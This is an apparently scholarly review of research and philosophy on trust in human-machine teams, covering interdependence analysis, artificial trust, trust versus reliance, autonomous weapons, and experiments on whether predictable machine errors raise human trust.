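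One of their examples is a robot that can avoid obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive over one. A person can help by looking at a picture of the obstacle and answering yes or no. For this to work, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask dependably before driving on (predictability). The person doesn't need to foresee every turn the robot makes.

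The table covers what teammates are able to do, but a teammate may be able to do a job and still not do it. In 2021 Johnson and Bradshaw extended the table to include trust. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, object that this extension considers trust only in the performer and does not divide it into parts that are easier to assess. They replace it with three questions:

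- **Competence:** can they do it?
- **Willingness:** will they do it?
- **External factors:** do the circumstances and rules allow it?

The designer answers these questions separately for the person working alone, the machine working alone and the two working jointly. Willingness can depend on the role. For example, someone might be happy to carry a light box alone, unwilling to carry it with a robot, and glad to have the robot's help with a heavy one.

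The following hypothetical table is for a rescue worker and a robot searching a burning house. The three marks in each cell stand for competence, willingness and external factors, in that order.

| Task | Worker alone | Robot alone | Jointly | Feasible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | All five |
| Search a smoke-filled room | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ | Robot alone |
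| Decide whether an image shows a person | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | Joint work only |
| Fetch a first-aid kit on request | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | Worker alone |

The commander has forbidden the worker to enter smoke-filled rooms. She is unwilling to review all the images without help, and the rules require a person to confirm what the robot finds. The robot could carry a first-aid kit, but its software makes it finish searching before it responds to requests.

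The five possible arrangements are the worker alone, the robot alone, the worker with optional support from the robot, the robot with optional support from the worker, and mandatory joint work. Optional support requires that the performer could do the task alone and that joint work is also feasible. One cross rules out an arrangement, and the designer chooses among those that remain.

Every tick is a prediction, although none of the three questions mentions predictability. Whoever fills in the willingness mark for the first-aid kit has to know the robot's priorities. A tick also doesn't show how certain the prediction is. A robot that searches 80% of rooms properly gets either a tick or a cross for competence, although whether 80% is good enough depends on how serious a miss would be.

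### Tests of the analysis

Centeio Jorge and her co-authors first tried a longer version of the table in two interviews, each with two researchers in human-machine interaction. The participants found it overwhelming to fill in 24 cells for every task, and the final version has nine.

They then held an online focus group with two firefighters and three researchers. The firefighters' department already had a remote-controlled robot. The group had twenty minutes to fill in a table for a version of the robot that could move by itself and look for people in a burning building.

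The five participants completed the exercise together, and four said it would help with planning. But they struggled with the definitions, and 23 of their remarks were about what the roles meant. For example, they weren't sure whether a firefighter steering the robot by remote control was performing the task, supporting the robot or working jointly with it. A team that can't agree on who is performing a task will also find it hard to say who has to predict whom. Some participants also wanted answers between yes and no, and a way to choose among the feasible arrangements.

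A test with nine people can show whether specialists can use a table and where they get stuck, but not whether the table produces better teams. Nobody carried out a mission planned with it, or compared the plan with one made some other way. The test also gives little evidence of whether different planners would reach the same answers, since the focus group filled in a single table together.

A larger experiment tested Johnson and Bradshaw's claim that interdependence helps people calibrate their trust. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) had 80 people rescue victims in a simulation with a software agent called RescueBot. In the first type of team, each partner could do everything alone. In the second, each had separate jobs. In the third, they could choose to work jointly, which was four times faster, and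 in the fourth, they had to do everything jointly.

RescueBot forecast rain three times and advised whether to take shelter. Its second forecast was wrong, and it apologised. After the third forecast, which was correct, trust returned to its original level except in the two groups that worked jointly. Those groups' trust ratings also matched RescueBot's trustworthiness most closely, which Verhagen and colleagues interpret as a sign of better calibration.

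The slower recovery may well have been sensible, since one correct forecast is a weak reason to forget a wrong one. But the differences between the groups over time were small, and the mistake was about the weather rather than the rescue work. So the experiment doesn't show that people learned more about RescueBot by working closely with it. They may have minded its mistake more because they depended on it more.

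### The machine's estimate of the person

Mutual predictability also requires the machine to anticipate what the person will do. Before a robot leaves a heavy door for its partner to open, it needs to estimate whether she can and will. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, call such an estimate artificial trust. They define it as a machine's belief about how trustworthy a teammate is for a particular task and context, and they distinguish it from human trust.

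In their model, the machine estimates the person's competence and willingness from evidence such as her past performance and stated preferences, and then decides who should do what. Its decisions, and the way it explains them, affect how much she trusts it and how she behaves, which gives the machine new evidence.

A robot's estimate of its partner's ability can change that ability. If the robot rates its partner as bad at reading images and stops giving them to her, she gets no more practice and the robot gets no evidence that its estimate was wrong.

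Such an estimate is also difficult to check, because there is no independent measure of how trustworthy the person is. De Visser and his co-authors suggest measuring whether using the estimate improves the team's performance and the person's satisfaction and trust. That is a sensible test of the whole system, but a team could do well despite a poor estimate. Performance and satisfaction can also conflict, for example if the person most enjoys the task she is slowest at.

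Klein and colleagues warned that adaptation, such as assigning tasks by a changing estimate, could make an agent less predictable. An experiment proposed in the artificial trust paper would help test whether telling people the plan in advance is a remedy. One version of a simulated rescue robot would ignore the person's preferences, another would assign tasks according to them, and a third would also tell her the plan before the first mission. If announcing the plan makes the robot easier to work with, designers may be able to build robots that adapt without surprising people as much.

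Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep two models. A "trust-out" model would estimate how far the robot should trust each teammate, and a "trust-in" model would estimate how far they trust the robot. The evidence for trust-in would include how often people delegate tasks to the robot, override it, watch it closely or keep their distance. The robot might try to repair their trust if the trust-in estimate fell, and might monitor a teammate more closely if its own trust in that person fell.

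Evidence for trust-in is ambiguous for the same reasons as behavioural measures of trust. An operator may override a robot because she has information the robot lacks, and in that case an apology from the robot would waste her time.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt want these models to help teams keep trust "good enough" for the task, an aim they call trust satisficing. A team may need to raise trust or give people more control, but it may also need to dampen trust when the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, for instance with a timely warning about its limits.

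The right choice depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the rescue worker needs a confidence of 0.85 to send the robot into a room, but has only 0.8. If the robot succeeds in 90% of such rooms, showing her its record could solve the problem. If it succeeds in only 70%, raising her confidence to 0.85 would make her trust sufficient but badly calibrated. Telling her the true figure and having a second team check the room would be better, since the second check lowered the confidence she needed to 0.60 in the earlier example.

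Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before a mission on when control will pass between people and robots. A slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have much less. They expect such an agreement to make the robots more predictable and clarify who is responsible for what. Without it, a robot could cause an automation surprise by handing back control halfway through a search.

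Managing trust during a mission also requires measuring it without stopping to ask people questions. Webb and Hunt describe a study in which 22 participants each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Participants found it especially frustrating when a robot stood nearby but did not respond.

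Webb and Hunt suggest that a loss of synchrony could be an early sign that trust is falling. But people also move out of step with a robot because they have seen something in another room, and a robot can't use a correlation from a small study to tell which has happened. Webb and Hunt accept that such measures need more research, and their system for managing trust is still only an outline.

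## The view that trust needs more than predictability

A colleague can be easy to predict and plan around even if nobody trusts him. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff know how he will react to bad news, so they keep it from him.

Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, but most psychological research on trust in AI draws on their model, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). So it matters whether Mayer and colleagues' objection also applies to machines.

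### A willingness to be vulnerable

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control him. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust is a willingness to take a risk. Relying on someone is one way of taking that risk.

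People can cooperate without trusting each other in this sense. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague who would willingly cheat him, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for trying. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from confidence, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People are confident in Luhmann's sense when they don't think about risk at all, as when someone leaves home every morning without considering taking a weapon. Trust involves recognizing that others could let you down and going ahead anyway. So an operator who is 90% sure of a robot, and knows how it could harm her if it fails, can still trust it in Luhmann's sense.

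The case of the boss who shoots the messenger does little to weaken the view that trust is confident reliance on a predictable partner, because on that view the operator must already expect behaviour that helps her. Another of Mayer and colleagues' cases is harder to answer. Suppose a colleague predictably behaves well, but only because strict controls force him to. His co-workers can plan on his good behaviour, yet they might refuse to be vulnerable to him if the controls were gone. A defender of the simpler view could correctly reply that they can predict his behaviour well under present conditions and poorly under others. But the defender would then be conceding that people need some idea of why a partner behaves well to know how long the good behaviour will last.

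Trust may not require the behaviour to be helpful. The philosopher Pruss notes that someone can trust a referee to decide fairly while hoping for a decision in their favour. He suggests that trusting a person to do something means believing that she will do it intentionally, as part of functioning properly, and because she is disposed to function that way. Deciding fairly is part of a referee's proper functioning, whether or not the decision suits the players. Punishing messengers is not part of a boss's proper functioning, so on this account nobody can trust him to do it, even if they are sure he will.

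Mayer and colleagues name three characteristics that make a person trustworthy:

- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A good analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

Someone can have two of ability, integrity and benevolence but lack the third. In one example, a mentor is able and honest but has no particular attachment to an employee. She might hesitate to tell him about her mistakes, since he could use them to help the company at her expense. Predictability appears in the model mainly as consistency, which counts towards integrity but is not enough for it, because a person can be consistently selfish. Lewis and Marsh's components of trust in robots, by contrast, include predictability but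 not benevolence.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Philosophers usually ask how trust differs from reliance. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which greatly influenced the modern debate, begins with the fact that people can't always guard the things they care about. A traveler who can't take her rubber tree with her, for example, has to leave it in someone else's care. Baier distinguishes trusting the caretaker from merely relying on him.

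Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, recounts Annette Baier's best-known illustration. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg relied on it. If he had stayed home one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by appealing to goodwill. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, a person who trusts someone relies on him to take care of things out of goodwill towards her, not out of fear or by accident. But relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust. A swindler like Bernie Madoff may rely on his victims' goodwill, yet it would be odd to say that he trusts them. The philosopher Cogley calls this the trickster problem.

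Later accounts therefore add to goodwill or replace it. Karen Jones argues that trust requires optimism about the other person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley argues that it requires a commitment instead. For example, if a man regularly brings too much lunch and his colleague eats the leftovers, she is only relying on him. But if they have planned to eat together and he forgets the food, she can reasonably feel betrayed.

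Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. In predictive trust, one person relies on another and believes that the other will prove dependable. In affective trust, the first person also thinks that the other ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. Other philosophers emphasise responsiveness to trust. People often notice when someone trusts them and try to live up to it, so trusting them can make them more dependable.

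Most of these accounts leave little room for trust in machines. Hawley's example is a shelf that gives way under a vase. The shelf may disappoint its owner but can't betray her, and the same seems true of a robot that drops a hose. Jones writes that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, although she allows that an agent might be artificial.

Close monitoring also seems to undermine trust. If someone says she trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows his car, she doesn't seem to trust him. She could buy extra insurance for the car and still trust him. By this standard, the team that won the Virtual Robotics Challenge hardly trusted its robot, since the operator previewed and corrected its actions. The team still relied on the robot well enough to win, so at least some joint work doesn't require this kind of trust.

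### Vulnerability and control

Greenberg and Marble apply the idea of vulnerability to machines in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*. They complain that engineers tend to translate it as risk or uncertainty, which are easier to express as probabilities. A machine teammate's failure has personal consequences for the people who work with it, and some of the harm, such as worry, can occur even if the task gets done.

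Proponents of this view illustrate the difference between trust and prediction with the sentence "I trust the machine to fold my laundry". The speaker may mean that she is willing to be vulnerable to a bad result, or she may only be predicting that the machine will succeed.

Vulnerability in these teams is also one-sided, because a machine has nothing to lose. Greenberg and Marble think people will therefore doubt whether a machine shares or understands what matters to them. That doubt would remain even if the machine's record were excellent.

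People usually protect themselves from a partner's mistakes by keeping control, for example with an override. Greenberg and Marble argue that this removes the opportunity for trust. They criticise a review that opens with Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, then reports an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when they controlled it. Under that definition, it is unclear what the experiment measured.

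The criticism is fair, but an operator can have control over a robot and still trust it. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires a willingness that doesn't depend on control. An operator with an override therefore trusts the robot if she would also work with it without one, though her behaviour won't show whether she would.

Greenberg and Marble helped develop a virtual-reality game in which a person and a robot have to cooperate to escape from a room full of heights and pits. The robot can save its partner or betray them. The developers chose the threat of falling because they wanted participants to feel vulnerable, and they doubted that most people felt that way in economic games, where participants may lose money the experimenter has just given them.

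### Situations nobody has tested

In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks ask when soldiers could trust a weapon that selects and attacks targets without an operator, responds to changes in context and makes its own longer-term plans. They distinguish thin trust, which means knowing what a partner will do, from thick trust, which means knowing why it acts as it does, including its values and dispositions. Thin trust requires predictable and reliable behaviour and works only in familiar contexts, while thick trust extends to new ones.

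Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because battlefields change quickly and training can't cover everything that might happen. An autonomous weapon may do something new even in a familiar context, so soldiers will find it hard to predict. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they can't understand it as they understand each other. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy will mean less trust.

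In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. He says it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation without understanding what it prioritises.

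Knowing a robot's priorities can help an operator predict what it will do in situations its track record doesn't cover. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a room affect what a rescue robot should do, such as whether there is smoke, whether someone is calling for help and whether the robot's partner is hurt. These can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A record of 100 rooms covers fewer than a tenth of these combinations, even if no two rooms were alike. But if the robot always responds to the most important feature present, an operator who knows how it ranks the ten features can predict its response to all 1,024 combinations, though she has to assume that it keeps to the ranking.

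To trust a partner, a person must find its values acceptable, as in Mayer and colleagues' account of integrity. Understanding those values is not enough, since a soldier may understand an enemy's values perfectly well.

Someone who thinks trust needs only predictability could treat values, like integrity, as one more thing to predict. This seems right for planning, but it leaves out what a partner owes someone he has betrayed, such as an explanation or an apology. It is doubtful, though, that a weapon owes a soldier anything of this kind.

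Soldiers seem to consider more than a weapon's behaviour. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that US service members' trust in AI partners depends on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Such oversight resembles the strict controls on the well-behaved co-worker described by Mayer and colleagues. It can make a system safer to use without making the system more trustworthy.

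### Trust without goodwill

Some recent philosophers think that people can trust machines in a literal sense. They treat this trust as a useful shortcut that requires no goodwill. Viehoff discusses several of their accounts:

- C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as reliance with an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope when she stops asking whether it will hold. People would get much less done if they kept questioning everything they depend on.
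- Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors describe "simple trust", which is a willingness to rely on something without looking for further information about whether it is up to the job.
- Philip Nickel defines trust as giving someone or something discretion over a thing of value, while expecting it to serve its purpose. A doctor can trust a diagnostic system in this sense, but she directs any blame for its failures at the designers.

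These accounts sometimes disagree with the older ones about people as well as machines. Here is how four of them would apply to Kant's walk and to a rescue robot:

| What turns reliance into trust | Did Königsberg trust Kant to take his walk? | Can a rescue worker trust a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | No. He didn't walk for the townspeople's sake. | No. It has no goodwill. |
| A commitment (Hawley) | No. He had promised them nothing. | Only if a robot can make commitments. |
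| Discretion and a purpose (Nickel) | No. It wasn't his job to keep time for them. | Yes, if she gives it discretion and expects it to do its job. |
| An unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Yes, once they stopped wondering whether he would come. | Yes, once she stops questioning whether it will succeed. |

Viehoff treats the choice between agent-centred and broader accounts of trust as a design problem. He asks which concept would serve people best, rather than what trust really is. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance and help to explain cooperation, distrust and how people feel when trust fails. He finds that neither kind of account is clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

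Viehoff doesn't think betrayal favours the older accounts, because many failures of trust between people fall short of it. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't show up, he feels slightly annoyed. He argues that surprise is what minor failures share with serious betrayals, and tools can also surprise their users. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert, for example, feels more than disappointment.

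If surprise is all that matters, as this reply suggests, trust is again hard to distinguish from confident prediction, since people are surprised whenever a confident prediction fails. Cogley's explanation of betrayal preserves the distinction because it takes feeling betrayed to mean feeling that someone has violated or ruptured an important relationship. It is not obvious that a violinist has that kind of relationship with a bow.

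Nguyen's account also fits badly with Lee and See's advice to calibrate trust. If a robot searches only 80% of rooms properly, its operator shouldn't stop asking whether it will succeed. On Nguyen's account, she doesn't trust the robot if she keeps asking, but under Lee and See's definition she can trust it to the right degree and still check its work.

Viehoff makes a better argument from distrust. Critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" worry that it misleads people about what the systems can do and obscures the responsibility of the companies behind them. Viehoff answers that if nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either. People could only decline to rely on it, which is little use when a large company has more or less forced the machine on them.

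He thinks being able to distrust technology is probably worth the risk of some misplaced trust. He admits this depends partly on how people would use the words, which is hard to predict. He sees some reason to prefer an account like Nickel's, which extends trust to machines but keeps the expectation that they should do their job.

### How people rate robots

People are willing to rate machines in moral terms. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they developed a questionnaire for this in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) records that they started with 62 items and eventually cut these to 16. Eight items are about performance, including "predictable", "consistent", "skilled" and "someone you can count on". The other eight are moral, and include "sincere", "candid" and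 "principled".

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested a version of the questionnaire in an experiment with 759 people after exclusions. Each participant read about a robot in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and either rated it from 0 to 7 on each item or answered that the item did not fit. They then read that the robot's behaviour had changed, and rated it again.

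In the airport story, the robot picked out suspicious travellers for searches. For some participants, it went from completing the task 7 times out of 10 to either 10 or 4. For others, it went from following most of the airport's procedures to either following all of them or disregarding them.

Ratings of reliability and capability changed together, and so did ratings of ethics and sincerity. Ullman and Malle call the two groups capacity trust and moral trust. Capacity trust accounted for about 35% of the variation in how ratings changed, and moral trust for about 29%.

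The two groups of ratings were not fully separate, because each also responded to changes meant for the other. The changes meant to affect capability and sincerity had little effect on any of the ratings. A robot that starts to disregard procedures is also harder to predict, so part of the drop in its moral ratings may reflect lost predictability. Participants risked nothing by reading a story, so their ratings are weak evidence of trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense.

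Whether performance or morality matters more for trust seems to depend on the machine. Everett and colleagues cite research on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. They point out that moral trust only requires people to treat the machine as a moral agent, even if it isn't one.

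### What a designer should build and test

Part of the dispute is only about words. If an engineer measures how often a robot fails and shows the operator the result, it makes no practical difference whether we say she is calibrating the operator's trust or, as Greenberg and Marble would prefer, the operator's reliance.

The dispute matters more when machines with the same record have different priorities. Suppose one rescue robot prioritizes finishing its search and another prioritizes its partner's safety. The two behave identically as long as the partner is safe. If safety and the search conflict in one room in 200, a record of 100 rooms has a 61% chance of containing no conflict.

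A designer who thinks that trust requires more than a good record should therefore stage such conflicts. If the robot protects its partner in 59 out of 59 staged conflicts, she can be 95% confident that it does so at least 95% of the time in conflicts of that kind. In ordinary work, the team would have to work through about 11,800 rooms to encounter 59 conflicts. However, she can only stage the conflicts she thinks of.

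Roff and Danks suggest several ways for soldiers to learn why a weapon acts as it does. A specialist could work with it, much as a handler works with a military dog. The whole unit could train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues similarly want tests of an autonomous system to cover whether people can understand its goals, its intent towards them and its limitations. They would combine these tests with scenario-based training.

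The view also affects what a machine should do after it fails. Greenberg and Marble note that people who trust a partner mainly for his integrity or benevolence don't lose much trust when he performs badly. They object to seeking the same tolerance for a robot by having it apologise, because a machine generally can't state what it is sorry for and may be unable to change what it does next time. Such an apology can improve people's opinion of a robot that is no better than before. An explanation of what went wrong and when it could happen again would be more useful to them.

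Telling operators a machine's priorities helps only if the machine acts on them. The same is true of the written values that some developers give their AI models. If a robot's stated priorities don't match how it acts, its human partner will confidently make wrong predictions in new situations, where she has no record of its behavior to check them against.

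## Does predictable behaviour raise trust when performance is equal?

If trust is confident reliance on a predictable partner, people should trust a machine more when it becomes easier to predict, even if it does its job no better. To test this, researchers must hold the machine's reliability fixed, because reliability and predictability usually rise together. Suppose a rescue robot searches 70% of rooms properly and fails at random in the rest. An operator who always expects it to succeed will be right 70% of the time. If engineers raise its success rate to 98%, she will be right 98% of the time. The robot is now both better and easier to predict, so she might trust it more for either reason. A fair test needs two machines that fail equally often, only one of which fails in a regular pattern.

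### The missile-defence experiment

Daronnat and colleagues built this comparison into their missile game, with one pair of reliable agents and one pair of unreliable ones. A fifth agent had no built-in error.

The 30 players, mostly postgraduate students, first played alone and then with each agent, in an order that the researchers balanced to cancel out the effects of practice. Each session had three 90-second rounds. Missiles appeared every four seconds in the first round, every two seconds in the second and every second in the third, and they fell faster each time. Besides rating their trust, the players filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The averages were as follows:

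| Agent | Missiles hit | Player's steering time per round | Workload | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (player alone) | 64% | 25.12 s | – | – |
| Reliable, errors to one side | 82% | 5.34 s | 9.64 | 7.82 |
| Reliable, scattered errors | 72% | 10.61 s | 11.57 | 6.28 |
| Unreliable, errors to one side | 60% | 24.18 s | 14.62 | 2.16 |
| Unreliable, scattered errors | 58% | 27.68 s | 15.47 | 2.17 |
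| No built-in error | 98% | 1.02 s | 4.79 | 10.61 |

Among the reliable agents, players trusted the predictable one about 1.5 points more and steered for half as long when working with it. Both differences were more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Players also found the predictable agent less demanding to work with.

With the unreliable agents, predictability made no difference to trust and only a small difference to workload. But this is weak evidence that people don't care whether a bad machine is predictable. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge that they made these agents so inaccurate that players had trouble noticing any difference in how the agents erred. The trust ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. And players steered for about as long as they did with no agent, so they had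 mostly stopped using the agents' help.

One passage in Daronnat and colleagues' methods section contradicts their tables by giving the 70% hit rate to the two agents labelled "unreliable" in the tables. The tables are almost certainly right, and the figures above follow them. Players hit more missiles with the two agents labelled "reliable" in the tables than they did alone, and fewer with the other two.

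The same contradiction appears in an earlier paper by Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020), *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, which reports the same averages from the same 30 players. The two papers therefore count as one experiment. In the earlier paper's tables, the researchers labelled the agents by bias and variance instead of predictability, which describes more exactly what they tested. They concluded that systematic bias is preferable to random variance.

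### Errors that a player can correct

A steady offset is easy to predict and easy to correct, so it is hard to tell whether the players valued being able to predict the agent or to correct it.

An aiming error has a constant part and a random part. If *b* is the constant offset and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scatter around it, the average squared error is

*b*² + *σ*²

A player who learns the offset and steers against it removes *b*² from the average squared error, leaving *σ*². For example, without correction, an agent with an offset of 40 pixels and a scatter of 30 has the same average squared error, 2,500, as an agent with no offset and a scatter of 50. After correction, the first agent's error falls to 900, while the second's stays at 2,500.

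Two agents can perform equally well alone but differently with a player, as happened in the experiment. The reliable agents both scored about 70% alone. With a player's help, the predictable one's score rose to 82%, while the unpredictable one's rose only to 72%, even though players spent twice as long steering it. Players therefore saw better results from the predictable agent.

The better results could account for the whole difference in trust. The agent with no built-in error had a hit rate 26 percentage points higher than the agent with scattered errors, and its trust rating was 4.33 points higher, or about 1.7 points of trust for every 10 percentage points. The reliable, predictable agent's hit rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of its scattered counterpart, so we would expect players to rate it at about 7.9, and they rated it at 7.82. This is a rough calculation from three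 averages, and it doesn't fit the unreliable agents. Players trusted them less than their hit rates would suggest, perhaps because players who did most of the steering credited themselves with the hits.

A defender of the link between predictability and trust could reply that this is how the link works. Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns whether an agent will help, and an agent whose errors can be corrected helps more. That seems right, but it limits the finding to correctable errors, and some errors are easy to foresee but impossible to correct. An aiming aid that always froze when three missiles fell at once would be predictable in those moments, but the experiment gives no reason to think players would trust it more than one that froze at random.

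The measure of trust adds to the uncertainty. Players gave a single rating, which could reflect how well the agent aimed or how well they knew where it would aim. They didn't rate how predictable they found each agent, so the researchers can't show that the players who noticed the regular errors were the ones who trusted the agent more. Longer questionnaires measure perceived competence and predictability separately. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used the Trust in Automation questionnaire, which has one subscale for reliability and competence, another for understanding and predictability, and a third for trust itself.

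Perhaps predictable errors raised trust by making the missile game less tiring. Higher workload went with lower trust in that game, with a correlation of −0.73. However, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people trusted a robot more when the task itself was harder and their mental load was high. The 54 participants built pyramids of blocks with a robot arm, sometimes seeing the blocks directly and sometimes only through cameras. In the missile game, a poor agent both created work and reduced trust, which would produce the correlation even if workload itself had no effect on trust.

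### Constant and variable faults in a simulated plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied faults in a simulated process plant, whose operators could leave a component on automatic or control it by hand. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large fault that was always the same, a finding that a later study by Moray and others also supports. Lee and See conclude that a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size.

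These experiments didn't hold performance equal, but the difference strengthens the conclusion. The constant fault was the larger of the two, so if operators had been responding only to the size of the error, they would have trusted the machine with that fault less.

Correctability is still a problem, though. If a pump always delivers ten litres a minute too little, its operator can set it ten litres higher. If it is sometimes three litres over and sometimes three under, no setting will fix it. Lee and See themselves write that trust can develop when a fault is systematic and operators can work out a strategy for controlling it. The timing of recovery also fits this explanation. In studies they cite, trust fell when a lasting fault appeared, then recovered as operators learned to accommodate it, although the machine had not improved.

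Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that had no effect on how well the whole system performed. So operators judge how a machine behaves as well as what the team achieves with it. But according to Muir and Moray, they mainly judged the machine's competence. A predictable machine might therefore gain trust because its behaviour looks competent.

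The way distrust spread also suggests that operators were judging competence. When they distrusted one function of a component, they trusted another function of the same component less, but their trust in independent components did not change. If they had been judging only how well they could predict each function, a fault in one would not have given them reason to doubt the other, unless they suspected a common cause.

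More recent attempts to repeat this work found smaller effects. Lee concluded that whether a failure occurred, and of what type, had relatively small effects on trust. Operators seemed to care more about whether a failure posed a critical risk than about its type. These results don't overturn the older one, because small samples make it hard to tell a weak effect from no effect. Still, it is now risky to treat the advantage of constant faults as settled.

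### Knowing about a fault in advance

Telling operators about a fault beforehand is in some ways a cleaner test than changing the fault, because the machine and its errors stay the same and only the operator's ability to foresee the errors changes.

Lee and See cite work by Riley from 1994 in which people relied on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault. They also describe a study in which pilots used a display that predicted aircraft paths but was only partly reliable. Knowing about this limitation helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. Daronnat and colleagues describe a similar result from a threat-assessment task, where telling people about an agent's errors improved their calibration and performance, although too much detail overloaded them.

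These findings suggest that an expected fault does less damage than a surprising one. They don't show that expecting faults raises trust, because two of the three concern calibration, and calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it. Riley's finding concerns reliance, and people may rely on a machine for reasons other than trust.

A warning can also preserve trust by lowering people's expectations, even if it doesn't help them predict a particular error. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find out that it isn't. Someone who has heard that a robot misses people in three rooms out of ten will be less shocked by the first miss, but still won't know which room it will happen in. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could tell one group only how often the robot fails and another that it fails in smoke. If both groups kept their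 trust equally well after a failure, the warning would have worked by lowering their expectations.

### Robots that stopped answering

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* describes an attempt to study predictability outside the laboratory, in a converted department store in Bristol. Twenty-two people, including a police officer and a firefighter, searched a large floor for imagined gas leaks with two wheeled robots. When participants found a damaged pipe, they had to call one of the robots over to inspect it with them. The robots appeared to act on their own, but two experimenters were driving them.

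For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes. These participants ended the experiment with less trust than the others. They also sent more messages, about 35 each compared with 12, partly because their searches took longer. But they also sent messages at a higher rate, about 4.2 a minute compared with 2.0.

The number of messages reflects how often calls failed at least as much as how uncertain participants were, although the researchers took frequent messages as a possible sign of low predictability. Participants who called a robot during the outage got the reply that it was unavailable, so they called again or tried the other one. One participant described standing still and pressing the button repeatedly.

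It isn't clear that the outage made the robots less predictable. They kept to their routes around the edge of the room and turned down every call, so after a call or two a participant could have predicted the next refusal. But the robots clearly lost the ability to help when needed. The experiment shows that people trust unresponsive robots less, but it can't show what predictability contributes because it didn't hold performance equal.

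In interviews afterwards, participants were asked whether capability, predictability or integrity mattered most. Most chose capability, and predictability was the second most common answer. One person who chose predictability said that if the robots do the same thing every time, you know they are doing it right, but added "as long as they do it right". That participant, at least, valued predictability in a machine that was already competent. This fits the missile game, where predictability raised trust only in the reliable agents.

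### Decision aids and generative AI

Users of a decision aid accept or reject its advice, and often have no equivalent of nudging the crosshair. This should make it easier to separate predictability from correctability, but few researchers have tried. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States reviewed research on why people trust machine teammates less than human ones even when the machine is more accurate. Their search terms included predictability, and only three studies met their criteria.

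As described, none of the three studies varied predictability while holding accuracy fixed. In one, people preferred a person's forecasts to those of a more accurate algorithm. In another, researchers varied the accuracy of a quality-control aid from 30% to 90%, and people's trust gradually came to match it. In the third, people sometimes accepted wrong advice about images when it looked convincing.

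Someone may still have run the right experiment. Dreslin and Baweja included only studies of how a teammate's error rate affects trust, so they would probably have excluded one that kept the error rate constant and changed only the pattern of errors. They also define reliability as how predictably a teammate produces the same outcomes over time, and by that definition two equally reliable machines can't differ in predictability.

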